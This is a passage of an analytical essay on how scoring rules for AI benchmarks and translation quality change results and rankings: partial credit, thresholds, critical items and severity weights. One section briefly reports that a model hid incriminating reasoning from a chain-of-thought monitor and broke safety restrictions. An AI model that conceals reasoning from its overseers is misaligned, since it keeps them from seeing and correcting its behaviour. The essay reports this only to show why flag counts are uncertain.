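| Threshold | 1 if *k* / *n* is at least *t*, otherwise 0 | It is as good as a perfect one above the line and worthless below it |
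| Convex | *f*(*k*), where each extra pass earns more than the one before | It is worth something, but less than its share of the requirements |
| Critical-item | *c* − *λ*(1 − *m*), or 0 if that is negative | Its value depends mainly on the core requirements |

In the last rule, *c* is the share of critical checks that pass, *m* is the share of the other checks that pass, and *λ* is the most that failing the other checks can lower the score. For the leaflets, the threshold is 75%, and the convex rule gives 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00 for zero to four passes. The checks for the limit and the warning are critical, and *λ* is 0.3.

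| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All-pass | 50% | 0% |
| Proportional | 75% | 75% |
| Threshold | 50% | 100% |
| Convex | 62.5% | 50% |
| Critical-item | 50% | 85% |

The models tie under proportional scoring, A wins under two rules, and B wins under the other two. Lowering the threshold to 50% would give both models 100%. A pharmacist who reads every leaflet and throws away the faulty ones gets two usable leaflets from A and none from B. A pharmacist who hands out every leaflet unread would do better with B, because half of A's leaflets lack the safety information.

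All-pass scoring is useful when people disagree on the number of opportunities, because it gives the same result if the evaluator splits a requirement into parts or lists it several times. A unit that fails the requirement fails either way. In the earlier example, writing the warning as three criteria reversed the order of two leaflets, but all-pass scoring would have given both of them zero with either list. The results of the other four rules depend on how the evaluator divides the requirements.

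This holds only if the grader makes no mistakes. Each extra criterion gives the grader another chance to mark a met criterion as failed, which is why MBABench-2.0 tolerates a few violations. A longer list therefore makes it harder to pass every criterion, even when the added criteria check nothing new.

### Rescoring the same trials

Most benchmarks publish only a final score for each trial, so readers can't rescore the trials under another rule. For the Messier collection, Krsteski and colleagues gathered 923,158 records from 30 benchmarks. Three of these, HarveyAI-Lab (legal work), τ²-bench (the successor to the customer-service test τ-bench) and TheAgentCompany (office tasks), had separate results for several checks per task. The researchers scored each trial by whether it passed every check (all-pass), by the share of checks it passed, and by whether it passed at least half. They also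 counted near-passes, trials that passed at least 80% of their checks but not all.

| | HarveyAI-Lab | τ²-bench | TheAgentCompany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Checks per task (average) | 60 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Passed every check | 0.17% | 80.0% | 15.1% |
| Average share of checks passed | 29.27% | 89.2% | 34.0% |
| Passed at least half | 30.28% | 98.5% | 35.2% |
| Near-passes | 8.2% | 0% | 1.1% |
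| Rank correlation, all-pass and proportional | 0.975 | 1.000 | 0.986 |

The legal benchmark has the largest gap, with about 48 near-passes for every full pass. Each of its 1,000 tasks has between 23 and 194 criteria, and a language model judges each criterion. Five agents tried each task once, so fewer than ten of the 5,000 trials can have passed every criterion. Many of the near-passes may help a lawyer who reviews each document before using it, but perhaps not a client who files them unread.

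Even 0.17% is far more than independent errors would produce. If each criterion independently had a 29.27% chance of passing, the chance of passing all 60 would be about 1 in 10^32. Instead, the trials fall into two groups. The 30% in the first passed at least half their checks, so the rest must have averaged about 20% or less.

τ²-bench has no near-passes because its tasks have few checks. A trial needs at least five checks to pass 80% of them and still fail, and few if any of these tasks have that many. The small number of checks also explains the high score under the 50% rule, since an agent that passes one check out of two counts as successful. The three percentages are consistent if 18.5% of trials passed exactly half their checks.

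The rankings changed much less than the scores. With five agents, a correlation of 0.975 means that one rule tied two neighbouring agents and no pair changed order. With 18 agents, seven pairs of neighbours swapping places would give 0.986 if there were no ties. Krsteski and colleagues warn that they compared few agents on each benchmark, so these correlations describe their runs, not how the rules affect rankings in general. The five agents on the legal benchmark also used models of very different strength, from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their order was easy to preserve.

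### Three statements out of four

An examination board in Vietnam gives less than proportional credit for partly correct answers. Since 2025, the national school-leaving examination has included questions with four statements that candidates mark true or false. Candidates get 0.10 points for judging one statement correctly, 0.25 for two, 0.50 for three and 1.00 for all four. These questions account for 4 of the 10 points in ten of the eleven subjects.

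Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, gave eight models 632 questions from 21 of these examinations and marked them by the official rules. They define a model's shortfall as what it loses compared with proportional credit, averaged over its *Q* four-statement questions:

Shortfall = (1/*Q*) × the sum of (0.25*a* − *f*(*a*))

where *a* is the number of statements the model judged correctly in a question and *f*(*a*) is the official mark. A question costs nothing if the model gets all four statements right or all four wrong. It costs 0.25 points if the model gets two or three right.

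| Model | Statements right | Official points per question | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 0.949 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 0.948 | 0.020 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.5% | 0.881 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.6% | 0.884 | 0.042 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 75.6% | 0.597 | 0.159 |

Qwen3.5-27B got fewer statements right than Claude Sonnet 5 but scored slightly higher, because its errors were in fewer questions. It got all four statements right in 81.0% of questions. If its errors had been independent, that share would have been 0.926^4, or 73.5%, and its average mark per question would have been about 0.860 instead of 0.884. A model with Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy could score anywhere from 0.869 to 0.932 under the official rule, depending on how its errors were spread across questions.

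Small differences in marks can change a candidate's rank considerably. On the 2025 History examination, proportional credit would put Qwen3.5-27B at the 90th percentile of 481,293 candidates, but the official rule puts it at the 77th, roughly 60,000 places lower. The lower figure is the fair one because the candidates were also marked under the official rule. Comparing a model with people requires marking both by the same rule, whatever its merits.

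Nguyen and colleagues see the convex rule as an institution's refusal to give credit for knowledge it can't rely on. But on a short test, the rule can also reward luck. They compared the models with a fixed pattern of answers that someone could write without reading the exam questions. On the 2026 Biology exam, the pattern and Qwen3.5-27B each got 11 of 16 statements right. The pattern earned 2.35 points, with 2, 4, 1 and 4 right in the four questions, while Qwen earned 1.75, with 3, 2, 3 and 3.

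The convex rule rewards guessing less than proportional credit does. Tossing a coin for each statement earns an average of 0.31 points per question, compared with 0.50 under proportional credit. But under the convex rule a single statement can be worth half a question, so a mark based on four questions depends heavily on chance.

### Which failures can be critical?

Scoring an output by the number of checks it passes treats a missing daily limit and a paragraph that runs onto a second page as equal faults. A critical-item rule treats them differently, but these rules can vary in how severely they penalize a failed core requirement.

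Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) test agents on 120 PowerPoint tasks in *PPT-EVAL*. They use the formula in the first table, with *λ* set to 0.3. They adapted it from Mind2Web 2, a test of web research. In Mind2Web 2, a task scores zero if any critical check scores zero. If all the critical checks pass, the score is the average of the other checks. The table applies both rules to an invented task with three critical checks and two others.

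| Critical checks passed | Other checks passed | Mind2Web 2's rule | Gandhi and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 |

Gandhi and colleagues changed the rule because current agents often complete only part of a presentation, and a score of zero doesn't reflect that progress. In one task, an agent had to add a circle to a diagram of virtual processors, but it put the circle in the wrong place and didn't update the rest of the diagram. This attempt scores zero under the older rule but gets some credit under the new one. Partial credit is sensible for slides, where someone can see that a circle is in the wrong place and move it. It would be a poor rule for the pharmacist, because a leaflet with the warning but no daily limit would score between 0.20 and 0.50.

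Both rules give nothing for meeting only the minor requirements, whereas simpler schemes can reward an agent for doing no work. In *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) break a computer cluster on purpose and score how an agent responds. The agent earns 0.20 for noticing the fault, 0.30 for the right diagnosis, 0.30 for fixing it and 0.20 for causing no further damage. They argue that an agent that found and diagnosed a fault before running out of time shouldn't score zero, which is reasonable because an engineer could use the diagnosis. But an agent that did nothing would normally score 0.20 for causing no further damage, and one that noticed and diagnosed the fault but left the cluster broken would score 0.70 if it did no further damage.

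Partial scores are also harder to assign consistently than zeros and full marks. To test their rubrics, Gandhi and colleagues had people produce PowerPoint files that were untouched, slightly improved, mostly finished or perfect. The automatic score fell in the expected range for all the untouched files and 89% of the perfect ones, but for only 62% of the mostly finished files and 44% of the slightly improved ones. Many of the mismatches involved files near the middle of the scale, where the automatic score and the human judgment fell on opposite sides of 0.5.

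Partial credit can reveal a difference that the success rate hides or reverses. Two agents using Claude 4.5 Opus were compared on the 30 hardest tasks. One clicked through PowerPoint like a person and completed 35% of the tasks perfectly. The other edited the file through code and completed 30%, a gap of only one or two tasks. But the code-based agent's average score was well ahead, at 0.61 against 0.48. It had poor access to some features, such as diagrams and design themes, which may be why it often did most of a task but couldn't finish it.

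### Credit beyond full marks

Benchmark developers have another reason to avoid pass/fail scores. Once the best agents pass nearly everything, the test can no longer rank them, and developers usually write a harder one. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that much of this saturation comes from the scoring rather than the tasks.

Part of their evidence is that pass/fail results are too coarse to separate close competitors. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software faults, the top ten were within 3.6 percentage points of one another in September 2026, and no two differed significantly. Stricter tests also rejected 17.7% of the fixes that the benchmark's tests had accepted from the median agent. This error rate varied by about two points between agents, more than the 0.2 to 0.4 points that typically separated neighbours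 on the leaderboard.

Pass/fail scoring also gives no credit for beating the standard. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which a better solution earns more points. Nearly half of all runs on the benchmark beat the median human contestant. When ranked by contest points, the top ten models fall into three statistically distinguishable groups. If a pass means matching the median contestant, five models pass 39 of the 40 contests and all ten fall into one group.

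Dong and colleagues scored the same runs in three ways: as pass or fail, with partial credit up to a reference result, and with credit both below and above that result. The table shows how many groups each method could distinguish among the leading models.

| Benchmark | Pass/fail | Credit up to the reference | Credit beyond it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
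| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster software projects) | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (data-science competitions) | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Partial credit for work that fell short helped only on SWE-fficiency. On ALE-Bench and AlgoTune, the gain came from crediting work that exceeded the reference. On MLE-bench, where pass/fail scoring still separated the leading models, graded scoring made the ranking slightly coarser.

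Raising the pass threshold on ALE-Bench instead would have separated some strong models but left most weak ones tied. If a model must match the contest winner to pass, the top ten of the newer models split into two groups, but 89% of the older models score zero on every contest. A graded score can separate models at both levels, which a single threshold can't do.

The score that the paper proposes is

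Score = *G* × log(*J* / *J*₀) / log(*J*₁ / *J*₀)

where *J* is the agent's result, *J*₀ a baseline and *J*₁ the reference, and the fraction can't go below 0 or above 3. *G* is 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the reference makes a program four times as fast. An agent that doubles the speed scores 0.5, one that matches the reference scores 1, and one that makes the program 16 times as fast scores 2. A program that runs fast but gives wrong answers scores 0, so even this graded system begins with an all-or-nothing check.

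The method requires a measurable quantity. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a command-line benchmark, compares a quantity such as running time with a limit in 18 of its 89 tasks and then discards the figure. When Dong and colleagues reran 13 of those tasks and kept the figures, three models tied on passes. On one task that all three always passed, Claude Opus 5's median solution was 10.9 times as fast as the original program, while the other two models' solutions were 1.3 times as fast. The researchers acknowledge that reports and other work graded with a rubric have neither a clear acceptance test nor a single quantity to improve.

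### Would anyone accept the work?

The opposite view is that partial scores make work that nobody would use look better than it is. Cognition, which makes coding agents, takes this position in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). It argues that models have already shown they can write correct code, so a benchmark should test whether a project's maintainer would merge the change, meaning add it to the official version. Cognition kept that criterion in FrontierCode 2.0, launched in October 2026.

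A merge decision reflects faults that tests miss, such as code that works but ignores the project's conventions. It is also a decision that maintainers make in real projects, where nobody merges 80% of a change. If reviewing and repairing a faulty change takes a maintainer as long as writing a new one, the change has no value, and all-pass scoring correctly gives it no credit.

Maintainers send some changes back for correction and merge them later, so a near miss can save work. They may also accept a change without finding it faultless. For example, all-pass scoring on Gerek and colleagues' model-written rubrics would have rejected 88% of the fixes that maintainers had accepted. An evaluator who wants to know whether someone would accept the work should ask that person, or at least check that the scoring rule reproduces their decisions.

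A benchmark may have to combine several checks into one verdict. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes one such benchmark in *FrontierCode 1.1*. The benchmark uses hidden tests and a rubric written by the project's maintainers, which covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions.

Epoch AI has applied the same idea to its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and holds the models to the standard it expects of employees. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65% on the rubrics. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered six models. None met the employee standard on any task, but Claude Fable 5.2 had a higher average score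 than GPT-6.2 Astra, 82% against 65%.

All-pass scoring gives all six models zero, so it can't rank them. That zero is the relevant result for a manager deciding whether to hand over a whole task without review. An employee who will finish the work needs to know how much remains, and the averages suggest that Fable leaves about half as much undone as Astra (18% of the points compared with 35%). This assumes that points correspond to effort. If the missing part of a research plan is the central idea, supplying it may take longer than writing the rest of the plan.

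### When the ranking moves

For rules that depend only on the number of checks passed, an evaluator can tell in advance whether the choice of rule could change the order of two models. If every unit has the same number of checks and zero passes earn nothing, then

Average score = the sum, over each *k*, of (extra credit for the *k*th pass) × (share of units with at least *k* passes)

The scoring rule determines only how much credit each additional pass adds. With four checks, proportional scoring adds 0.25 for each pass, and the Vietnamese rule adds 0.10, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.50 for the first through fourth passes. All-pass scoring gives all the credit at the fourth pass, and a 75% threshold gives it all at the third. If one model's share of units with at least *k* passes is no smaller than another's for every *k*, it can't score lower under any of these rules.

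| Share of leaflets that pass | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 check | 100% | 100% |
| At least 2 checks | 100% | 100% |
| At least 3 checks | 50% | 100% |
| All 4 checks | 50% | 0% |

Model B leads at three checks and model A leads at four, so the winner depends on the rule. If evaluators publish these shares, readers can apply whichever rule suits them. The test doesn't cover critical-item scoring, which also depends on which checks failed.

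The same choice arises again when an evaluator combines many tasks into one benchmark score, and there it can have a larger effect on the ranking. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, examined two tests in which agents make software faster. GSO counts the tasks on which an agent at least matches an expert's speedup. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup on each task by the expert's and takes the harmonic mean of these ratios:

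Score = *N* / (1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + … + 1/*r*_*N*)

where *N* is the number of tasks and any ratio *r* below 0.001 counts as 0.001. A failed change counts as no speedup. Suppose an agent matches the expert on 497 of 498 tasks and fails one where the expert made the program 1,000 times as fast. The failed task adds 1,000 to the denominator and each of the others adds 1, so the score is 498/1,497, or 0.33. If the expert had only doubled the speed of that program, the same failure would have left the score at 0.998. GSO's rule would give 99.8% in both cases.

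Eight agents appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards, which rank nine of the 28 possible pairs in opposite order. The agent using GPT-5 was seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. Some of these differences arise because the benchmarks use different tasks. When Chen and colleagues applied GSO's kind of rule to the SWE-fficiency results, the number of pairs ranked in opposite order fell to six.

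Under the harmonic mean, a few tasks can determine the agents' ranking. The ten worst of the 498 tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of each agent's denominator, and one task alone made up a third of the denominator for Claude Opus 4.5. Chen and colleagues raised the lowest possible ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2 to the denominator. Six of the eight agents changed rank, and eight of the 28 pairs of agents changed order. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from third to first, swapping places with Claude Opus 4.5. They don't claim that 0.5 is the right floor, and a user who can't tolerate a single very slow program may prefer the official floor of 0.001.

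*DMAIC-Bench* uses a harmonic mean within each task, where it can distort the result less. The mean combines four shares: how many of the required methods the agent used, how many of the methods it used were appropriate, how many of its numbers were right, and how many of its decisions to continue or stop were right. The benchmark then lowers the result for misuse of statistics and sets it to zero if the agent looked at withheld data.

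One of its tasks concerns people who inspect circuit boards by eye. GPT-6 Astra calculated that the inspectors' agreement was still too poor after new instructions (a kappa of 0.55, when the task required 0.60). It should have stopped there. It reported the problem and then ran four more analyses that depended on reliable inspection. A third of its methods were appropriate and half of its decisions were right. If the other two shares were 1, which fits the published reward, the harmonic mean is

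4 / (1/1 + 1/0.333 + 1/1 + 1/0.5) = 0.571

An ordinary average of the four shares would be 0.71, and all-pass scoring would give zero. The report stated that the check had failed, so a plant manager who only needed to know whether to trust the inspectors could have used it.

According to *DMAIC-Bench*, combining the shares in other ways doesn't change the verdicts on individual decisions. This must be true, because the reward is calculated from the verdicts, but it doesn't show that the models would keep their order. Several of the 13 models have rewards within 0.01 of each other, and a different rule could easily reorder them. Rewards range from 0.38 to 0.66, but on first attempts each model chose correctly in only 10% to 25% of the cases where it should have stopped or changed course. The model with the highest share of correct choices in those cases ranked eighth by reward, although it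 beat the overall leader by only one decision in 52.

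## Severity and importance weights

Many factories have assigned demerit points to defects by severity, so that a typo counts less than a ruined order. In a well-known scheme from the Bell System, the old American telephone monopoly, a very serious defect gets 100 points, a serious one 50, a moderately serious one 10 and a minor one 1. The inspector divides the total points by the number of units.

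Suppose the stationery printer treats an incorrect order as very serious, a damaged or incomplete one as serious, and a typo as moderately serious. The seven defects in its fifty orders then total 280 points, or 5.6 per order. A rival whose fifty orders contain fourteen typos and no other defects has twice as many defects but only 2.8 points per order. Most customers would probably prefer the rival, so weighting defects by severity improves the comparison.

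Weights have also made the figure harder to interpret. Unlike a defect rate of 3.5%, 5.6 demerits per order is not a share of anything. The same 280 points could come from 28 typos, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell which defects produced it.

### One critical error or 25 minor ones

Translation companies and researchers use a similar system called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of European Union research projects. As in the scheme that Almaghout and colleagues studied, annotators mark each error and record its type and severity. They then look up the penalty for that severity. Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026), in *LQM*, use a version of this system for Arabic dialects. A minor error costs 1 point, a major one 5 and a critical one 25, and

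Score = 100 × (1 − total penalty / number of words)

with a minimum of zero.

Suppose a translation of the pharmacist's leaflet changes "no more than eight tablets a day" to "no more than eighteen". If this is the only error in 100 words and the annotator calls it critical, the translation scores 75. A translation with 25 slightly clumsy phrases but no factual errors also scores 75, as does one with five major errors.

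Whether these weights are reasonable depends on what the points measure. If they measure editing time, the critical error's weight is too high, because an editor can change "eighteen" to "eight" in seconds but may need half an hour to fix 25 clumsy phrases. If they measure harm to patients, its weight is far too low. A ratio of 25 to 1 might be about right for hotel reviews, where the worst likely result is a disappointing holiday.

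Dividing by the number of words also makes the penalty for an error depend on the length of the text. The same wrong limit in a 500-word leaflet lowers the score by only 5 points, although the patient is in just as much danger. In a translation of 25 words or fewer, one critical error brings the score down to zero, and further errors can't lower it. Magdy and colleagues graded sentences from transcribed conversations, many of which are probably that short, so a critical error in their data often gives a sentence a zero regardless of what else it gets right.

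*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) introduced a scheme that many later studies have followed. The penalty is 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. A passage too garbled to analyse gets 25 points, and annotators mark at most five errors in any other passage, so 25 is the maximum penalty for any passage. Minor punctuation errors get only 0.1 points, partly because software can easily correct them. The distinction between major and minor errors depends mainly on a different criterion, whether something is a true error or only an imperfection.

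They left out the critical level because its definition often depends on context and they expected annotators to disagree about it. This probably makes the grades more consistent, but a wrong tablet limit then loses 5 points, the same as a serious grammatical mistake.

### How a major error came to cost five points

Freitag and colleagues kept the penalty for a minor error at 1 and tried penalties from 1 to 10 for a major one. The MQM standard recommended 10. For each penalty, they resampled their data and checked how much the ranking of translation systems changed. They chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart.

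The published results cover ten sets of English-to-German translations, three by people and seven by machines, and allow a rough recalculation with other weights. The three human sets rank first to third at any weight because they have the lowest totals for both major and minor errors. Among the machines, only systems with adjacent ranks change places. For example, OPPO beats eTranslation when a major error counts for 5 points but narrowly loses when it counts for 1.

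Almost any weights produce nearly the same ranking here, mainly because systems that make fewer major errors also tend to make fewer minor ones. The choice of weights therefore matters little for this comparison, and the ranking can't be used to tell which weights are right.

Choosing weights for their stability can favour the wrong ones. Suppose a test finds an average of 100 minor errors and one critical error, and both counts vary as independent rare events do, so the variance of each equals its average. If a minor error counts for one point and a critical error for *w* points, the standard deviation of the total is √(100 + *w*²), which increases with *w*.

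| Points for a critical error | Average total | Standard deviation | As a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 10 | 10% |
| 25 | 125 | 27 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 91% |

The total score is most stable when critical errors have almost no weight. An evaluator who chooses weights only for stability will therefore tend to give rare errors low weights, however harmful they are. Ranking the systems by average translation length would probably be even more stable, but it wouldn't measure how serious their errors are.

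A later test shows that such a search can establish little. Qian, Orăsan and colleagues tried four sets of weights on translations of emotional Chinese social media posts in *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024). They drew two random samples of 5,000 translations, correlated the rankings of the scores, and repeated this 1,000 times. Penalties of 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors gave an average correlation of 0.27. The other three sets, including the 1, 5 and 25 that Magdy and colleagues use, gave about 0.05.

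The researchers adopted the first set because they judged it the most stable and because it gave a convenient range of scores. But a correlation of 0.27 is very low for a measure of stability, and the paper doesn't explain how they paired the translations in one sample with those in the other. If the pairs were unrelated, the correlation should be near zero with any weights. The result is therefore a weak reason to prefer any of the four sets.

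### Machines against 26 interpreters

The choice of weights matters more when those being compared make different kinds of errors. In *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, Ding (2026) compared five commercial systems with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students. All interpreted two parts of a prepared speech and two parts of an unscripted interview from English into Chinese.

Two experienced interpreters divided each text into about 25 segments, each with one key message. An error was major if it distorted or lost the key message, and minor if it affected only precision or detail. The score is

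Major-equivalent errors = major errors + minor errors / 5

so a lower score is better. The 5 came from informally asking ten working interpreters how many minor errors would do as much damage to communication as one major error. Both the median answer and the most common one were five. This is a small survey, but it at least asked about the effect of the errors, which a test of stability does not.

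Ding then recalculated the scores with other weights. The table covers the two strongest systems on the second part of each text. Each figure is the number of the 26 human performances that scored worse than the system, so higher is better for the system.

| Minor errors equal to one major error | System B, speech | System E, speech | System B, interview | System E, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
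| 3 | 22 | 17 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 21 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 18 | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| Minor errors ignored | 15 | 10 | 6 | 12 |

Ding concludes that the main pattern doesn't depend on the weights, and this is right for System B, which beat 15 to 22 of the human performances on the two parts of the speech and 3 to 6 on the interview. But some narrower conclusions do depend on the weights. System E beat most of the interpreters on one part of the speech when a major error counts as three or five minor ones, but fewer than half when it counts as ten.

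The reason is that people and machines failed in different ways. Under pressure, the better interpreters left out details and items from lists, which are mostly minor errors. The machines left out very little but more often got the meaning wrong. System B and one of the interpreters show the effect clearly:

| | Major errors | Minor errors | Score at 3:1 | Score at 5:1 | Score at 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
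| System B | 5 | 10 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Interpreter | 2 | 23 | 9.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 |

System B made 3 more major errors than the interpreter and 13 fewer minor ones, so the two are level when a major error counts as much as 13/3, or about 4.3, minor ones. Anyone who gives major errors more weight than that should prefer the interpreter. A listener who needs the argument of the speech may well do so, while someone who needs every item on the list may not. The break-even ratio is more useful to both of them than either score because they can apply their own weights.

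### Counting only serious defects

An evaluator can avoid choosing weights by counting only the defects above a certain severity. Microsoft does this in its tests for harmful content and defines the "defect rate" as the percentage of test instances that exceed a threshold on a severity scale. In manufacturing terms, this is the share of defective units, because a response with ten hateful sentences counts once.

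Microsoft's content filters grade material as safe, low, medium or high in severity. If an evaluator uses those four levels to grade 1,000 responses from each of two models, the number of defects for each model depends on which level is the lowest that counts as a defect.

| Responses at or above this level | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 (2.0%) | 50 (5.0%) |
| Medium | 10 (1.0%) | 21 (2.1%) |
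| High | 5 (0.5%) | 1 (0.1%) |

Model A has the lower defect rate if the threshold is set at low or medium severity, and model B does if it is set at high. A threshold is an extreme set of weights, in which every response below it gets zero weight and every response at or above it gets the same weight. If a developer's changes turned all of model A's high-severity responses into medium-severity ones, its defect rate at the medium threshold would not change.

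Publishing the number of responses at each severity level solves most of this problem, as it does with partial credit. If, for every level, one model has no more responses at or above that level than another model, it does at least as well under any threshold and any weights that rise with severity.

OpenAI compared two models in coding work by counting only flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour. It simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex, and reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many of these flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the set of tasks is fixed, an agent can't improve this figure by taking more harmless steps. The comparison leaves out lower-severity behaviour, which may not have fallen by the same amount.

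Counting flags can also miss defects, because a monitor has to detect the behaviour first. According to the same system card, Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it acts) and less likely to put incriminating information there. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, some of the drop could come from behaviour that the monitor missed. In OpenAI's other alignment tests, Astra also broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, so a real improvement is likely, but the factor of two is less certain.

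### Invented and missing facts in medical notes

Medical researchers often sort errors by their potential harm. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), clinicians checked 450 notes that language models had written from consultation transcripts, looking for hallucinations (statements the transcript didn't support) and omissions. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

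| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Share of errors that were major | 44% | 17% |
| Major errors per 1,000 sentences checked | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

A hallucination was more than twice as likely as an omission to be major. Major hallucinations were slightly more common than major omissions per sentence checked, but major omissions were more than three times as common per note. The per-sentence rates divide hallucinations by the number of sentences in the note and omissions by the number in the transcript. Any sentence in the note can contain a hallucination, but an omission can occur only where the transcript contains something that belongs in the note. Many transcript sentences are small talk or repetition,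 so counting them all makes omissions look rarer than they are.

A doctor who uses the notes should care more about the number of errors per note. By that measure, no weights are needed to tell which type of error is the larger problem, because the notes contained more omissions than hallucinations at both levels of severity. Omissions are nine times as large a problem as hallucinations if all errors count equally, 5.4 times if one major error counts as much as five minor ones, and 3.4 times if only major errors count.

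The labels describe potential harm. A doctor may correct a false diagnosis before it reaches anyone, and may be more likely to notice an invented symptom than a missing one. If so, omissions cause an even larger share of the actual harm than the table indicates.

### Weights on rubric criteria

Unlike demerits, points on a rubric also determine the denominator, so each criterion loses influence when someone adds another one to the list.

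Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, measure one result of this, which they call failure score retention. It is the highest score that an answer can keep after failing exactly one essential criterion and meeting all the others. If every criterion has positive points,

Failure score retention = 1 − (points for the cheapest essential criterion / total points)

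Suppose the pharmacist's rubric has 20 points, with 4 for the daily limit, 3 for the warning about other products, and 13 for style and layout. The limit and the warning are essential. A leaflet missing only the limit can still score 80%, and one missing only the warning can score 85%. Failure score retention is the higher of the two, 85%.

Across 60 human-written rubrics for professional and command-line tasks, retention averaged 95%, so an answer to a typical task could fail an essential criterion and still get what looks like an excellent score. This is partly because the rubrics are long, since a rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria, at least one of them essential, has a retention of exactly 95%.

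Better weights can reduce this problem only up to a point. If a rubric has *K* essential criteria, the lowest-weighted one can't carry more than 1/*K* of the points, so retention can't fall below 1 − 1/*K* for an answer that fails only that criterion. With five essential criteria, such an answer keeps at least 80% of the points, even if the nonessential criteria carry none. An evaluator who wants each of the five to be decisive needs a different kind of rule, such as critical-item scoring.

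Aich and colleagues also report that 10 of the 48 rubrics they could test gave more points to less essential criteria. This evidence is limited because the "experts" who judged what was essential were five profiles played by the model GPT-5.5, and a short list of criteria can show a slightly negative correlation by chance. The average correlation between the weights and the panel's judgments was only about 0.2, so people who write rubrics and a model that reviews them often disagree about what matters.

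Two papers from October 2026 seem to disagree about whether weighting is worthwhile. *Not All Criteria Matter* argues that equal weights are misleading. In its example, an answer that gives the wrong capital of France scores higher than one that gives Paris, because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing.

One method for setting weights has a language model compare the criteria two at a time and choose the more important one. The model compares each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if it is the same both times. A criterion that wins a comparison should get α times the weight of the other, where α is a fixed number. The method enters these ratios in a table and calculates the weights that fit them best (the table's principal eigenvector). If the comparisons contradict one another too much, the model repeats them.

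Suppose a rubric has three criteria: a correct answer, a heading and a friendly closing. The first is judged more important than each of the other two, which are judged equally important, so the weights are in the ratio α : 1 : 1. Compare a response that meets only the first criterion with one that meets only the other two. If α is 3, the correct response scores higher, with 60% of the points to the other's 40%. If α is 2, each gets 50%. Someone still has to decide how many minor criteria should equal one correct answer, and a longer list of minor criteria would need a higher α to keep the correct response ahead.

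On six sets of paired answers, this method agreed with the benchmark about which answer was better 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than equal weights did. The researchers chose α separately for each set, which may have helped, but the method still beat its strongest rival on average across four of the sets with every α they tried from 2 upwards. When they used the scores to train a small model, its win rate on one test rose from 16.7% to 23.5%, compared with 19.1% with equal weights.

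In *From Structure to Validity*, a comparison of model-written and expert rubrics, Qian and colleagues found little benefit from changing how criterion scores are combined. A weighting scheme from earlier research lowered accuracy by 1.0 point with one judge and raised it by 0.27 with another. Arranging the criteria in a tree and weighting them branch by branch lowered accuracy with both judges.

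However, their experiment started with a model's ratings of each criterion's importance from 1 to 5, so it tested whether a more elaborate method improves on rough weights rather than equal ones. The other paper's results fit this reading fairly well. Going from equal weights to a few rough levels of importance raised accuracy by 1.5 points on average, and going from those levels to full paired comparisons added another 1.1. An evaluator with limited time should probably sort the criteria into a few levels and spend the remaining time on the criteria themselves.

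Both papers test weights against judgments of which answer is better, which is a sounder standard than stability. But a rubric can rank most pairs correctly and still give 95% to an answer with a dangerous omission. Accuracy on pairs is therefore good evidence for weights used to choose between answers, but poor evidence for weights used to decide whether an answer is safe to use.

### Expected loss

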